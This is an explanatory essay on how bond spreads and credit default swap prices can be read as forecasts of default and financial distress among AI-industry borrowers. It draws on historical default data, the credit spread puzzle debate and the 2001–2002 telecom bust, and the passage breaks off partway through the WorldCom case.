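# Credit markets as forecasts of distress among AI developers and compute builders

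## What bond spreads and default insurance measure

Companies and governments borrow money in credit markets, where investors trade the resulting debt. Lenders who expect trouble ask for more interest, so the price of a company's debt gives some indication of how likely the company is to fail. Since 2025, analysts and journalists have watched these prices as a gauge of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. The five hyperscalers, the large cloud companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are on course to spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026 combined, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. That spending has outrun their earnings, and some now borrow to sustain it.

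One line of arithmetic converts a debt price into the odds of default, but the result depends on several assumptions, and reasonable changes to them can halve it. Those odds also cover only default, while most people who ask whether an AI company is fragile mean something broader.

### Bonds, yields and ratings

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower promises fixed interest payments and repays the face value on a set date. Until then, investors trade the bond at whatever price buyers will pay. That price determines the bond's yield, which is the yearly return to someone who buys today and receives every promised payment. A bond that will pay $105 in one year yields 5% at a price of $100. If buyers get nervous and the price drops to $98, it yields 7.1%.

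A bond's credit spread is its yield minus the yield of a government bond of similar maturity. The subtraction removes the part of the yield that has nothing to do with the borrower, since even the US government pays interest. Traders measure spreads in basis points (bp), or hundredths of a percentage point. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds on October 30, 2025, the thirty-year bonds paid 98 bp more than US Treasuries and the forty-year bonds 110 bp more, according to IESE Insight. An investor with $1,000 in the thirty-year bonds therefore earns $9.80 a year more than one who lent the same amount to the government.

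A credit rating is an agency's opinion of a borrower's creditworthiness, given as a letter grade. Debt rated BBB- or better is investment grade. Anything lower is high yield, or junk, and many insurers and pension funds can hold little of it. Agencies review their ratings occasionally and change them in steps, whereas spreads move all day. Two companies with the same rating can also pay quite different spreads.

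### Default insurance and credit events

A credit default swap (CDS) is insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. The buyer does not have to own any of the debt. *The CDS Big Bang* (Casey, 2009) gives the example of Cisco, where a quote of 150 basis points meant that protection on $10 million of its bonds cost $150,000 a year. Quotes are for five years of protection unless the dealer specifies otherwise.

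In North America, buyers have paid a standard 100 or 500 bp a year since April 2009, and an upfront sum makes up the difference from the quoted spread. In Casey's illustration, a buyer of $10 million of cover quoted at 198 bp pays about $414,000 at the start plus 100 bp a year. The quoted spread expresses both payments as one number that readers can compare with a bond's spread.

The seller owes nothing until a credit event occurs, which for a North American company means only bankruptcy or failure to pay. Before the 2009 reform, most contracts on investment-grade companies also covered restructuring, in which creditors have to accept worse terms, such as later repayment. Casey traces the restructuring clause to banks that used CDS to hedge their loans, and by 2009 those banks had become a smaller part of the market. Dropping the clause also made the insurance cheaper.

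European contracts kept restructuring as a credit event. In December 2025, an external panel ruled that a restructuring credit event had occurred at Ardagh Packaging Finance, after the industry committee had split. According to Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025), it was the first question the committee had referred to such a panel in almost a decade. Under the standard North American contract, buyers of protection would have received nothing for a restructuring with no bankruptcy and no missed payment.

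These committees decide for the whole market whether a credit event has occurred. In the design Casey describes, ten dealers and five investment firms vote, and 80% must agree to declare an event. Otherwise the question goes to outside reviewers. Someone has to raise the question within 60 days of the event. After declaring an event, the committee normally orders an auction of the defaulted debt, and the auction price becomes the recovery rate, the share of face value that creditors are taken to have recovered. If the auction ends at 35 cents on the dollar, sellers of protection pay 65 cents. The process takes weeks. For NFE Financing LLC, which missed a payment in late 2025, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2026) list a request dated November 21 and an auction on January 14.

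### From a spread to a probability

Suppose a seller insures $100 of debt for one year. Write s for the spread, R for the recovery rate and λ for the yearly default rate. The seller collects 100 × s. With probability λ the borrower defaults, and the seller pays out 100 × (1 − R). If the seller wants no reward for bearing risk, a fair premium equals the expected payout:

s = λ × (1 − R), and therefore λ = s / (1 − R).

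A bondholder is in nearly the same position as a seller of default insurance, earning the spread as a premium and bearing the loss if the company defaults. A brief in the Ardagh case, published by the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2025), applies this reasoning to a company already in trouble. If its bonds trade at 60% of face value, the payout would be 40%, and the CDS price is that 40% multiplied by the probability of a credit event.

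Converting a one-year default estimate to five years must take into account that a company can default only once. If the annual default rate λ stays constant, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−λT), so the chance of default within T years is 1 − e^(−λT).

A hypothetical borrower has a spread of 300 bp, and its creditors would recover 40% in a default, the figure traders conventionally use for ordinary unsecured debt. Creditors would lose the other 60%, so the yearly default rate is 0.03 / 0.6, or 5%, which comes to about 22% over five years. That 22% is the five-year implied default probability, the chance of default that would make the spread a fair price if investors wanted nothing for bearing risk.

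If the recovery rate drops to 16% and the spread stays the same, the implied yearly default rate falls to 0.03 / 0.84, about 3.6%, and the five-year probability to about 16%. The default rate falls even though lenders recover less, because the spread determines only the product of the default rate and the loss per default, here $3 of expected loss a year on each $100. If each default costs more, fewer defaults are needed to add up to $3.

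The recovery rate for AI borrowers is uncertain. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) mentions investors' doubts about the long-term value of the data centres that serve as collateral in some large deals. If those doubts are right, anyone who assumes the customary 40% recovery rate will overstate the chance of default and understate the loss when one occurs.

The formula also simplifies by assuming a constant default rate. A company with a large repayment due in its fourth year is not equally likely to default in each of the five years. Comparing the prices of one-year and five-year protection gives some idea of when investors think default is most likely.

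### What else a spread pays for

Real investors do want a reward for bearing risk, and they want to be paid for other things besides. Only one part of a spread, the expected loss, corresponds to a forecast of default. The made-up borrower's 300 bp might break down like this (the split is invented, for illustration):

- 120 bp for expected loss, which with 40% recovery means a default rate of 2% a year
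- 100 bp of risk premium
- 40 bp because the bond is hard to sell in a hurry
- 40 bp from pressure of new bond supply and from hedging demand

On these numbers, a well-calibrated forecaster would put the actual probability of default at about 10% over five years. Applying the formula to the whole spread gave 22%.

The same formula converts the 98 bp spread on Meta's thirty-year bond into a 1.6% annual chance of default, which compounds to 39% over the life of the bond. That would be a startling forecast for one of the five hyperscalers, which Aldasoro and colleagues show have historically carried much less debt than other US companies. Much of the spread presumably compensates investors for something other than expected default losses.

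Investors demand a risk premium because defaults cluster in bad times, when investors' other holdings are also losing money. The record since 1866 allows an estimate of the premium's size. The premium varies, however, and may be small now. The OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* finds that corporate spreads now mainly compensate for expected default losses, because investors have become more willing to take risk and bonds have become easier to trade. If so, the gap between the default probabilities implied by spreads and the actual probabilities is smaller in 2026 than usual, and a low spread gives lenders less protection if defaults exceed their expectations.

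The supply of bonds affects spreads because investors limit how much they hold of any one borrower or industry. The OECD puts the planned capital spending of nine large technology companies at $4.1 trillion between 2026 and 2030. If they fund half of it with bonds, those nine would account for an average of 15% of the world's historical yearly corporate issuance. In the euro market, the ECB already counts about €40 billion of hyperscaler bonds, and US big tech's share of new borrowing by non-financial companies is close to 10%. BNP Paribas analysts forecast that oversupply would widen investment-grade spreads by six or seven basis points by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. Seven basis points would add only about half a percentage point to a five-year implied default probability, but it would appear in the formula as extra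 default risk even if no borrower had become weaker.

A bank that has lent heavily to one company may buy CDS protection to hedge its exposure, whatever it thinks of the company's prospects, and if many banks do so at once, the premium rises. Other buyers may have no view of the company at all. S&P Global's *What Do Credit Default Swaps in the Technology Sector Signal* (2026) describes one cloud company whose CDS had become a convenient way to bet on the whole AI build-out. Insuring its debt cost 164 bp in February 2026, against an average of 68 bp for its peers. S&P Global also warns that a wider CDS spread does not imply imminent default. Comparing the CDS spread with the spread on the same company's bonds provides a partial check. Owning a bond and selling protection carry much the same risk, so when the CDS spread rises far above the bond spread, demand for insurance is a likely cause.

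Analysts can seldom separate these parts cleanly. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) attributed the late-2025 rise in hyperscalers' CDS spreads to both the volume of new debt and doubt about whether the projects would be profitable, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

All of these extras push the implied probability above the actual one, so people often treat it as a ceiling. That is safe only if investors have the expected loss about right. If they underestimate a borrower's risk badly enough, the implied probability will be too low even though the spread includes a risk premium. This can happen with a company that pays a spread of 60 bp in January and files for bankruptcy in December.

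### Default against distress

Distress covers any serious financial trouble, including default, a forced exchange of debt, a rescue sale or the loss of access to new money. Most of it can happen without a credit event. CDS give no protection against disappointing earnings, downgrades or falling bond prices, as the trade guide *Laying down the ground rules* points out.

Someone who foresees a company's collapse and buys default protection can still lose money. Suppose a company has $20 billion of debt and shares worth $100 billion. Its AI revenue disappoints, its shares lose 95% of their value, and it cancels half its data centres. Builders and equipment suppliers that were counting on those orders may go under. But the company keeps paying interest, so there is no credit event. If a stronger rival then buys the company and takes over its debt, bondholders have a better borrower than before,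 and the CDS spread falls.

A CDS covers default by a particular borrower, but technology companies increasingly use a project vehicle, a separate company that owns a data centre and borrows against it. If the vehicle defaults, CDS on the technology company do not pay out unless the technology company had guaranteed the debt and then fails to honour the guarantee. Rating agencies also commonly count a forced debt exchange as a default, while the North American CDS contract does not, so a company can appear in the agencies' default statistics without any seller of protection having paid out.

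A bankrupt data-centre owner can also keep running its machines under court protection, and its customers may hardly notice. A high spread therefore does not mean that an AI company's computers are about to shut down. A low spread is weak evidence that the company's shareholders, staff and building plans are safe.

### Who borrows for AI, and how

The largest borrowers are the hyperscalers, and they mostly sell bonds. The BIS puts their issuance at over $100 billion in 2025. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that a wider group of AI firms raised $243 billion in bonds that year, up from $79 billion in 2023. Their share of all bonds sold by non-financial companies rose from roughly 4% to 8%. Credit prices are most useful for these borrowers, since their bonds trade and they tend to have active CDS.

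Separate project vehicles owe much of the debt. Investors usually put equity into a vehicle, which borrows from private lenders to build a data centre. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may add guarantees. Its lease payments service the debt, most of which stays off its balance sheet. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". IESE Insight puts the total at roughly $65 billion for the hyperscalers, including $27 billion for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

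The lenders to such vehicles are often private credit funds, which negotiate loans directly and hold them to maturity. Aldasoro and colleagues find that these funds' outstanding loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to over $200 billion in about a decade, and could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) also lists independent developers, property trusts and structured finance as funding channels. Most private loans have no daily market price, so outsiders see little evidence when a lender is worried.

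AI developers, the companies that train frontier models, have contracts with chip makers and cloud companies that buy shares in them. In these deals, the developer commits to years of purchases of chips or computing power from its investors. The BIS calls this circular financing and criticises the poor disclosure of its terms. A developer's financial troubles could therefore reach its suppliers before they affect any debt the developer has issued. Data-centre leases often contain exit clauses, so the party left with an unwanted building may not be the one whose involvement reassured the lenders.

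### How big the boom is

By mid-2025, US spending on data centres and on factories for computer equipment had reached about 1% of GDP. Aldasoro and colleagues compared the rise in this spending, relative to GDP, with earlier investment booms. It was about as large as the American shale boom of the mid-2010s and about half as large as the rise in IT spending during the dot-com years. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom after 2005 were each more than five times as large as the AI boom.

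The dot-com comparison slightly understates the current boom, because for the 1990s it counts information-processing equipment and software bought by all kinds of firms, but for AI it counts only data centres and factories. On the broad measure, US investment in IT had reached 5% of GDP by mid-2025, above its 2000 peak. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports a Brookings paper whose central scenario, which includes power systems, has investment averaging 3.63% of GDP a year through 2032.

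A boom's size is a poor guide to the damage when it ends. GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after the earlier booms, and it slowed most after the dot-com boom, one of the smaller ones. The BIS's annual report describes a similar pattern with canals, railways, the electrification of the 1920s and the dot-com years. In each case, investors put more money into a real technology than it could repay, and a recession followed.

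The telecoms and shale busts are worth studying because they followed booms comparable in size to the AI boom, companies had borrowed heavily to build physical assets ahead of demand, and it is now known which companies failed. Merchant power, the building of power stations to sell electricity at market prices, is not in the BIS comparison but fits the same description. In all three cases, one can compare what the debt cost beforehand with what happened.

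### Four tests

A price can be right in one way and wrong in another, so the checking needs more than one test.

- Ranking: did the borrowers that failed have wider spreads than the ones that survived? Suppose three out of ten companies default and they are the three with the widest spreads. The ranking was perfect, even if every implied probability was three times too high.
- Level: did defaults come about as often as the prices implied? Of a hundred borrowers like the one at 300 bp, 22 should default within five years. If only ten do, the prices overstated the danger by a factor of two, and there were many false alarms, borrowers priced as likely to default that did not.
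- Timing: did prices move early enough for anyone to act? A spread that sits at 90 bp until six weeks before a bankruptcy and then jumps to 2,000 bp is no help to a lender who had to decide a year earlier.
- Loss: did prices foresee how much creditors would lose? If bonds trade on the assumption of 40% recovery and the auction ends at 16%, a seller of protection on $10 million pays $8.4 million and had planned for $6 million.

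The level test is hard to apply to AI because one company's default or survival cannot show that a 22% probability was wrong. Testing the level requires following many borrowers over a long time.

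## How well spreads have predicted defaults since 1866

The American corporate bond market has had enough borrowers and defaults to test how well spreads predict defaults. *Corporate bond default risk* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2011) collected the market's default rates from 1866 to 2008. Over those 143 years, lenders earned about twice as much in spreads as they lost to defaults. But the average spread did little to predict when defaults would occur.

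### Defaults come in waves

Between 1873 and 1875, during a railroad crisis, defaults amounted to 36% of the face value of the entire corporate bond market. Giesecke and colleagues found that the market had repeatedly suffered much worse clusters of defaults than the one in the Great Depression. A follow-up with data to 2010, *Macroeconomic effects of corporate default crisis* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2014), describes many severe crises in which 20–50% of all corporate bonds defaulted.

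The long-run averages look mild by comparison. The 2011 study puts the average risk premium at about 80 bp. Since spreads were about twice default losses, the average spread must have been around 160 bp, and defaults ate up the other 80 bp. If creditors recovered 40% of face value, losses of 80 bp a year mean that about 1.3% of bonds defaulted in an average year. The three years from 1873 therefore packed in about 27 years' worth of defaults. An investor who owned a slice of the whole market would have lost about 22% of face value, or more than thirteen years of spread income at the long-run average. (The 40% is a modern convention, and recoveries in the 1870s may have been quite different.)

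The result of the level test therefore depends heavily on the period. Default rates from a few quiet decades make spreads look far too wide, but including one wave of defaults like that of the 1870s removes much of the excess.

When railroads defaulted, courts appointed receivers to run the bankrupt lines, but according to *Off the Rails* (Cotter, 2021), the receivers lacked the legal tools to maintain operations fully. Local banks exposed to the defaults lost deposits, lent less and held more idle reserves. For the economy as a whole, though, Giesecke and colleagues find that corporate default crises did far less damage than banking crises, even though the total value of corporate bonds at times rivalled that of bank loans. These findings are compatible because a shock can seriously harm some towns while barely affecting national output. They suggest that the wider damage from a wave of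 AI defaults would depend a good deal on whether banks held the debt.

### What predicted the waves

Giesecke and colleagues used a regime-switching model to find out what came before the waves of defaults. Such a model assumes that the market is always in one of a few states, such as a calm one with few defaults or a crisis with many. It estimates the default rate in each state and the chance of moving from one state to another. Researchers can then check which financial and economic variables help predict the default rate.

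Stock returns, the volatility of stock returns and changes in GDP were all strong predictors of defaults. Credit spreads were not, which surprised the researchers because spreads, unlike the other measures, exist to compensate lenders for default. Spreads also did not adjust in response to past defaults, as they would if lenders who had just lost a lot of money demanded better terms from the next borrower.

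A likely reason is that the risk premium varies. Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Issuer Quality and Corporate Bond Returns*, point out that a spread can be narrow because defaults are unlikely or because investors are accepting a low return for the risk. Suppose that in one year investors expect to lose 60 bp to defaults and want another 100 bp for bearing the risk. Later they expect to lose 120 bp but want only 40 bp for bearing the risk. The spread is 160 bp both times, although expected default losses have doubled.

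Spreads can still rank companies well by risk even if their average does not predict the market-wide default rate. Suppose that five companies pay 100 bp and five pay 500 bp, two years in a row. None defaults in the first year, but three of those paying 500 bp default in the second. The average spread was 300 bp in both years, so it did not predict the jump in the default rate from zero to 30%. Yet a lender who had avoided the companies with wide spreads would have lost nothing. Giesecke and colleagues tested whether the average spread predicts the market-wide default rate. Comparisons of how well CDS, share prices and ratings predict defaults at individual companies test ranking more directly.

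If one AI compute builder pays three times the spread of a similar rival, that may well be evidence that it is the weaker of the two. A narrow average spread across the whole AI sector is much poorer evidence that no bust is coming.

The record covers 143 years, but waves of default are rare, so the result rests on far fewer independent cases. The data also stop in 2008, and the market's main borrowers changed completely over the period. Average spreads may predict defaults better today, but it would take a few more waves of default to find out.

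### How much of a spread is default risk

Halving the spread before converting it into a default probability, the simplest correction based on the long-run average, is not nearly enough for safe borrowers. In *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*, Hull, Predescu and White compared default probabilities implied by bond prices with those calculated from historical data. For a seven-year A-rated bond, well inside investment grade, the implied probability was almost ten times the historical one.

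A ratio of two for the whole market and a ratio of ten for A-rated bonds can both be right, because the same premium raises the ratio more when expected losses are small. Suppose every borrower pays a premium of 80 bp on top of its expected losses. A very safe company with expected losses of 9 bp a year then pays 89 bp, and the formula gives about ten times its true default rate. A weak company with expected losses of 400 bp pays 480 bp, and the formula overstates its default rate by only a fifth.

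At least two corrections therefore fit the long-run average. One treats half of the spread as expected loss, and the other subtracts 80 bp from the spread. The table shows five-year default probabilities under each, assuming 40% recovery.

| Spread | No correction | Half the spread | Spread minus 80 bp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bp | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| 300 bp | 22% | 12% | 17% |
| 1,000 bp | 57% | 34% | 54% |

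For safe borrowers, Hull and colleagues' result supports subtraction, though even that may leave the estimate too high, since a tenth of 8% is less than 1%. For weak borrowers, the right figure probably lies between the two columns. Greenwood and Hanson's evidence suggests that the premium is bigger for risky companies, so subtracting a flat 80 bp attributes too much of their spread to default risk. No single correction factor suits both a highly rated hyperscaler and a compute builder that sells junk bonds, because default risk accounts for less than half of the hyperscaler's implied probability but may account for a good part of the compute builder's.

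### The credit spread puzzle

Lenders might be charging a fair price for risk. To check this, economists need a theory of the fair price, and they have mostly used descendants of a model that Robert Merton published in 1974. In these structural models, the value of a company's assets fluctuates, and the company defaults if that value falls to a boundary that depends on how much the company owes. Economists tune the model until it produces about as many defaults as have actually occurred and gives shareholders a realistic reward for risk. They then calculate the spread lenders should charge and compare it with the actual spread.

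Huang and Huang ran a wide range of these models in 2003. According to *Explaining the Level of Credit Spreads*, the models typically explained only 20–30% of the spreads on investment-grade companies, leaving 70–80 bp of a 100 bp spread unexplained. This gap, known as the credit spread puzzle, is harder to explain than the ratio that Hull and colleagues reported, because the models already include a reward for bearing risk.

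Feldhütter and Schaefer challenged the puzzle in 2018. They measured spreads against swap rates, which are based on banks' borrowing rates, instead of government bond yields. With their estimate of the default boundary, a standard model matched average investment-grade spreads well, but a gap remained for high-yield bonds.

Later debate concerned the boundary, which nobody can observe directly. Imagine a company that owes $100, whose bonds trade at half their face value and whose shares are worth $10. At market prices its assets are worth $60, so its debt is 167% of its assets. If an economist instead counts the debt at its book value of $100, the assets appear to be worth $110 and the debt seems to be only 91% of them. Companies like this default often, so the economist will infer that companies default while their assets still exceed their debts, and will set the boundary too high. The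 model then predicts too many defaults for other companies, and therefore wider spreads, so the puzzle disappears because of the measurement error.

Bai, Goldstein and Yang (2020) made roughly this objection in *Is the credit spread puzzle a myth?* When they recalibrated the model to market values of debt, Feldhütter and Schaefer's results reversed, and the puzzle appeared in investment-grade bonds but not in high-yield bonds. They also rejected the assumption that company values move smoothly, because matching historical default rates required a model in which values can drop suddenly and investors demand a large premium for that risk. Feldhütter and Schaefer replied in 2023 with new estimates that exclude companies in the lowest rating category, where book and market values differ most.

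*The Global Credit Spread Puzzle* (Huang, Nozawa and Shi, 2025) is the most thorough recent test. It covers eight rich countries, using bond prices from 1997 to 2017 and default data from 1970 to 2017. It sorts investment-grade bonds into 24 groups by country and rating, and tries three estimates of the boundary for each group, including those of both sides in the dispute, which makes 72 comparisons. The standard model's spreads were significantly too low in 53 of them when measured against swap rates, and in 67 when measured against government bonds. Japan was the main exception.

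Huang and colleagues then added the difficulty of selling a bond to the model. They estimated it from the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, not from the spreads they wanted to explain. This cut the model's average underprediction of spreads from 92 bp to 26 bp for British BBB bonds and from 151 bp to 10 bp for Australian ones. Across the 24 groups, the number with significantly underpredicted spreads over swap rates fell from 17 to six. For spreads over government bonds, the number fell only from 21 to 12, so illiquidity explains a large part of the underprediction but probably not all of it.

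The dispute matters less than its intensity suggests for estimating default odds from a bond price, because on either view part of the spread does not reflect expected default losses. Feldhütter and Schaefer consider that part a normal reward for risk, while their critics attribute some of it to illiquidity or the danger of sudden collapse.

### Spreads late in a boom

These results are averages over good times and bad. The error that matters most for AI lenders may be temporary, with investors accepting yields that are too low for the risk just when borrowing is growing fastest.

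Greenwood and Hanson looked at which companies borrow. They reasoned that cheap credit makes the biggest difference to weak companies, so when weak companies borrow heavily, credit is probably too cheap. For each year from 1962 to 2008, they sorted American companies into ten bands by estimated default risk, then compared the bands of the heaviest borrowers with those of the companies that borrowed least or paid debt back. To cover a longer period, they also calculated the share of new corporate bonds rated junk in each year from 1926 to 2008.

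When issuer quality, measured by the gap between heavy and light borrowers, worsened by one standard deviation (about half a band), junk bonds returned 4.5% less relative to Treasuries over the following year. The effect was a little over half as large for BBB bonds and about a quarter as large for AAA bonds. Issuer quality alone explained 12% of the variation in junk bond returns one year ahead and 29% three years ahead. It still predicted returns after Greenwood and Hanson controlled for the level of spreads, so it contained information that spreads did not.

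Low returns on corporate bonds can come from widening spreads as well as from defaults. A bondholder's return over Treasuries is roughly the starting spread, minus the price loss if spreads widen, minus losses from default. Suppose junk bonds start at a spread of 400 bp. Spreads then widen by 100 bp, which costs a five-year bond about 5% of its price, and defaults take another 1.8%. The investor ends up 2.8% behind Treasuries, mostly because spreads widened. Greenwood and Hanson therefore tested spread changes and defaults separately, and found that years of poor issuer quality preceded both wider spreads and higher default rates on junk bonds.

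The growth of weak companies' debt was also a better warning than the growth of debt in general. A one-standard-deviation rise in debt growth among the riskiest fifth of companies was followed by 7.1% lower junk bond returns over the next two years, compared with 3.5% for the same rise among the safest fifth. This is somewhat reassuring about AI, where the largest bond issuers are strong companies, but it suggests that debt growth among the weaker compute builders would be a better warning than growth in AI debt overall.

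A boom in bond sales can also make default rates misleadingly low. A default rate is the number of defaults divided by the number of bonds. New bonds increase the number of bonds immediately, but any defaults take a few years. Greenwood and Hanson retell the investor Seth Klarman's account of this problem in the 1980s, when the financier Michael Milken sold new junk bonds on the assumption that they would default about as rarely as other recent issues. The AI bond market has the same problem. AI firms' annual bond sales tripled between 2023 and 2025, so much of the debt has had little time to default.

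Lenders may reasonably charge less in good times because they feel safer, but Greenwood and Hanson doubt that this fully explains why they accept so little. In 14 of the years since 1962, their measure predicted with 95% confidence that junk bonds would do worse than Treasuries over the next three years, and in 13 of those cases they did. No investor who understood the risk would accept a lower expected return on junk bonds than on Treasuries. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2018) adds survey evidence that professional forecasts of future spreads tend to be too optimistic when spreads are low.

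Investors may be making this error by extrapolating from the recent past. Greenwood and Hanson found that issuer quality deteriorated after periods with few defaults, which fits that explanation. But Giesecke and colleagues found that spreads do not respond to realised default rates, although they should if lenders were extrapolating. The findings may differ because Giesecke and colleagues' data start in 1866 and Greenwood and Hanson's in 1926. Or good times may affect who gets a loan more than they affect the average spread.

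Gilchrist and Zakrajšek tried to isolate investors' mood more directly. They removed from the average US spread the part that borrowers' default risk can explain and called the remainder the excess bond premium. When it is high, investors demand much higher yields for the same risk. According to Bordalo and colleagues, Gilchrist and Zakrajšek showed that this tightening of credit correctly anticipates recessions. A 2026 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, still uses the premium, combining it with the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, to estimate the price of credit risk. Boyarchenko and Elias (2026) report in the accompanying paper, *The Global Credit Cycle*, that their worldwide version explains up to 13% of the variation in individual bonds' returns three months ahead, more than rival measures of global financial conditions do.

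*How Credit Cycles across a Financial Crisis* (Krishnamurthy and Muir, 2017) uses a much wider sample, covering 19 countries over about 150 years, to study how spreads and economies behaved around about 40 banking crises. For 1869 to 1929, the spreads come from the prices of 4,464 bonds listed in London, as recorded in the *Investor's Monthly Manual*. Each spread is the gap between the yields of riskier and safer bonds within a country, divided by that country's average gap.

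In the five years before a crisis, spreads were about 25% too low, given the state of the economy and the growth of credit. In one regression, the gap was 34%, and 45% before the more severe crises. Spreads normally rise when credit grows quickly, as they should, since more debt means more risk. Before crises, they fell while credit grew. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Krishnamurthy and Muir 2025) keeps this conclusion.

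A 25% error in spreads is small compared with the usual excess of spreads over default losses. If a borrower who should pay 400 bp pays 300 bp, the implied five-year default probability is 22% instead of 28%. But actual losses change by far more than 25% in a wave of defaults. As a rough illustration, suppose the average spread of 160 bp had shrunk by a quarter, to 120 bp, just before the railroad crisis. With 40% recovery, the formula would have given a five-year default probability of about 10%, but defaults reached 36% of the market in three years. The implied probability is therefore about twice as high as it should be in most years, but can be several times too low in the few years just before a wave.

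Spreads reacted late. On average they climbed to 50% above normal in the year after a crisis began, and Krishnamurthy and Muir conclude that crises surprise investors. Among the crises, a rise in spreads that was one standard deviation larger went with about 7% lower GDP over the next three years. Jumps did more harm after long credit booms, when lenders were presumably more fragile. Lenders were in better shape when the Penn Central railroad failed in 1970, and the wider economy was barely affected.

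Krishnamurthy and Muir also tested whether narrow spreads warn of a crisis. Low spreads combined with fast credit growth were the strongest signal of a crisis within five years, but that test used averages from the whole 150 years, which nobody had at the time. The signal was considerably weaker when they used only data available at each date. It also weakened when they switched to other historians' lists of crises, and it predicted banking panics but not crashes in bank shares without a panic. Ordinary recessions did not follow low spreads, although López-Salido, Stein and Zakrajšek had found weak growth after low spreads in US data from 1929 to 2015.

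Share prices were among the better predictors of default in the 1866–2008 data, but booms also distort them. *Is Risk Mispriced* (2023) found that, in 17 countries over 140 years, a one-standard-deviation rise in credit growth was associated with expected returns on shares about 2% lower.

Some of the same conditions hold in 2026. The OECD finds that corporate spreads cover little more than expected losses, and AI companies are borrowing at a record pace. But the historical pattern is one of banking panics after broad credit booms, while AI borrowing is concentrated in one industry and comes largely through bonds and private funds. Lenders have good reason not to treat narrow spreads as proof of safety, but much less reason to expect a crash because of them.

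## Telecoms, 1996 to 2002: WorldCom and the fibre builders

The long record shows how inaccurate spreads are, on average, as forecasts of distress, but a lender has to decide about one company at a time. The telecoms bust of 2001 and 2002 provides individual cases, with names, dates and prices. Like today's compute builders, the telecoms companies borrowed to build ahead of demand.

A fibre builder digs trenches, lays cable and sells the capacity to telephone companies, internet providers and large businesses. Nearly all of the cost comes before the first customer. An analyst quoted in GlobalCapital's *Williams Communications Gets Ba3 Rating* said builders usually pre-sold some wholesale capacity during construction to cover part of the cost, then sold the rest once the network was running. Junk bonds paid for much of the remaining cost.

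Many of these bonds were discount notes. A builder might sell such a note for $55, pay no cash interest for five years while the debt grew to $100, and only then start paying. That suited a company with no revenue. It also meant that a hopeless builder could go for years without missing a payment, because it had none to miss. Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, list dozens of discount notes among the telecom defaults of 1996 to 2002. (Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, kept a count of junk bond defaults going back to 1971.)

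Nearly 70% of American junk bond deals in 2000 came from telecoms, according to Euromoney's *Best US high-yield market issuer*. Euromoney gave that award to Williams Communications, a fibre company that an energy group was preparing to list on the stock exchange. Williams had planned to raise $1.3 billion, but it enlarged the deal twice and sold $2 billion of bonds in September 1999, when other junk borrowers were cancelling theirs. The old telephone companies borrowed even more. Deutsche Telekom sold $14.6 billion of bonds in June 2000, and BT sold $10 billion in December. By then, borrowing had begun to slow. Telecom companies' international bond sales were $23 billion in the third quarter of 2000, less than half the second-quarter total, according to the BIS.

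### What the builders paid to borrow

Global Crossing, which ran an international fibre network, sold $1 billion of notes in January 2001 at 360 bp over Treasuries, according to The Royal Gazette's *Global Crossing completes sale of $405m of junk notes*. The company expected to issue the notes on January 29 and use the money to refinance bank loans (Global Crossing, 2001). Altman and Bana date its default to January 28, 2002, one day short of a year after the expected issue date.

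Assuming the usual 40% recovery, a spread of 360 bp implies about a 6% chance of default within a year and 26% within five. One failure cannot prove that 6% was wrong. The comparison with other borrowers is stronger evidence against the market's forecast, because the average junk bond yielded 944 bp over Treasuries at the end of 2000. That average includes many bonds already in deep trouble, so it makes a new issue look safer than it should. Even so, investors were charging Global Crossing well under half the average junk spread a year before it failed.

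Williams paid more, with coupons of 10.70% and 10.875% on its 1999 notes, according to FINRA's *Fixed Income Pricing System Additions, Changes, And Deletions* (1999). Ten-year Treasuries yielded 6.4% at the end of that year, so if the notes sold near face value, the spread was roughly 450 bp, or a bit more, since Treasury yields were lower when the notes were issued in September. The average junk spread at the end of 1999 was 497 bp, so investors treated Williams as an ordinary junk borrower. It defaulted 31 months after issue, on April 22, 2002. A 450 bp spread implies about an 18% chance of default over that time.

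Loans to XO Communications, the third big builder, fell in price while the company was still called Nextlink. GlobalCapital's *Telecom Names Keep Feeling The Heat* reported them at 91–92 cents on the dollar, down from 98–99, and attributed the fall to "market saturation", meaning that investors already held too much telecom debt. XO defaulted in 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in June 2002.

Once a builder was visibly failing, its bonds fell quickly. Global Crossing issued an earnings warning on October 4, 2001. GlobalCapital's *Global Crossing Plummet Continues* reports that bids for the company's 9.5% notes of 2009 dropped from 21 to 15 in a week. At the time, the rating agencies still had the notes at Ba2 and BB-, only two or three steps below investment grade. After the bankruptcy, more than three months later, the notes fetched about 9.

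### WorldCom, from supply problem to bankruptcy

WorldCom, America's second-largest long-distance telephone company, had grown by acquisition. It bought its rival MCI in 1998 for $40 billion and ended that year with $32.8 billion of debt. Its bonds were investment grade, so they attracted funds and insurers that had mostly avoided the fibre builders.

In the spring of 2001, the spread on WorldCom's 2010 bonds widened from 198 to 260 bp, which raised the implied five-year default probability from 15% to about 20%. Comparable bonds from AT&T, Qwest and Sprint barely moved. Traders interviewed for GlobalCapital's *Expected Mega-Issue Deflates Worldcom* said the spread had widened because they expected WorldCom to sell as much as $10 billion of new bonds, and buyers were waiting for a discount. One portfolio manager said "we like the name" and planned to buy.

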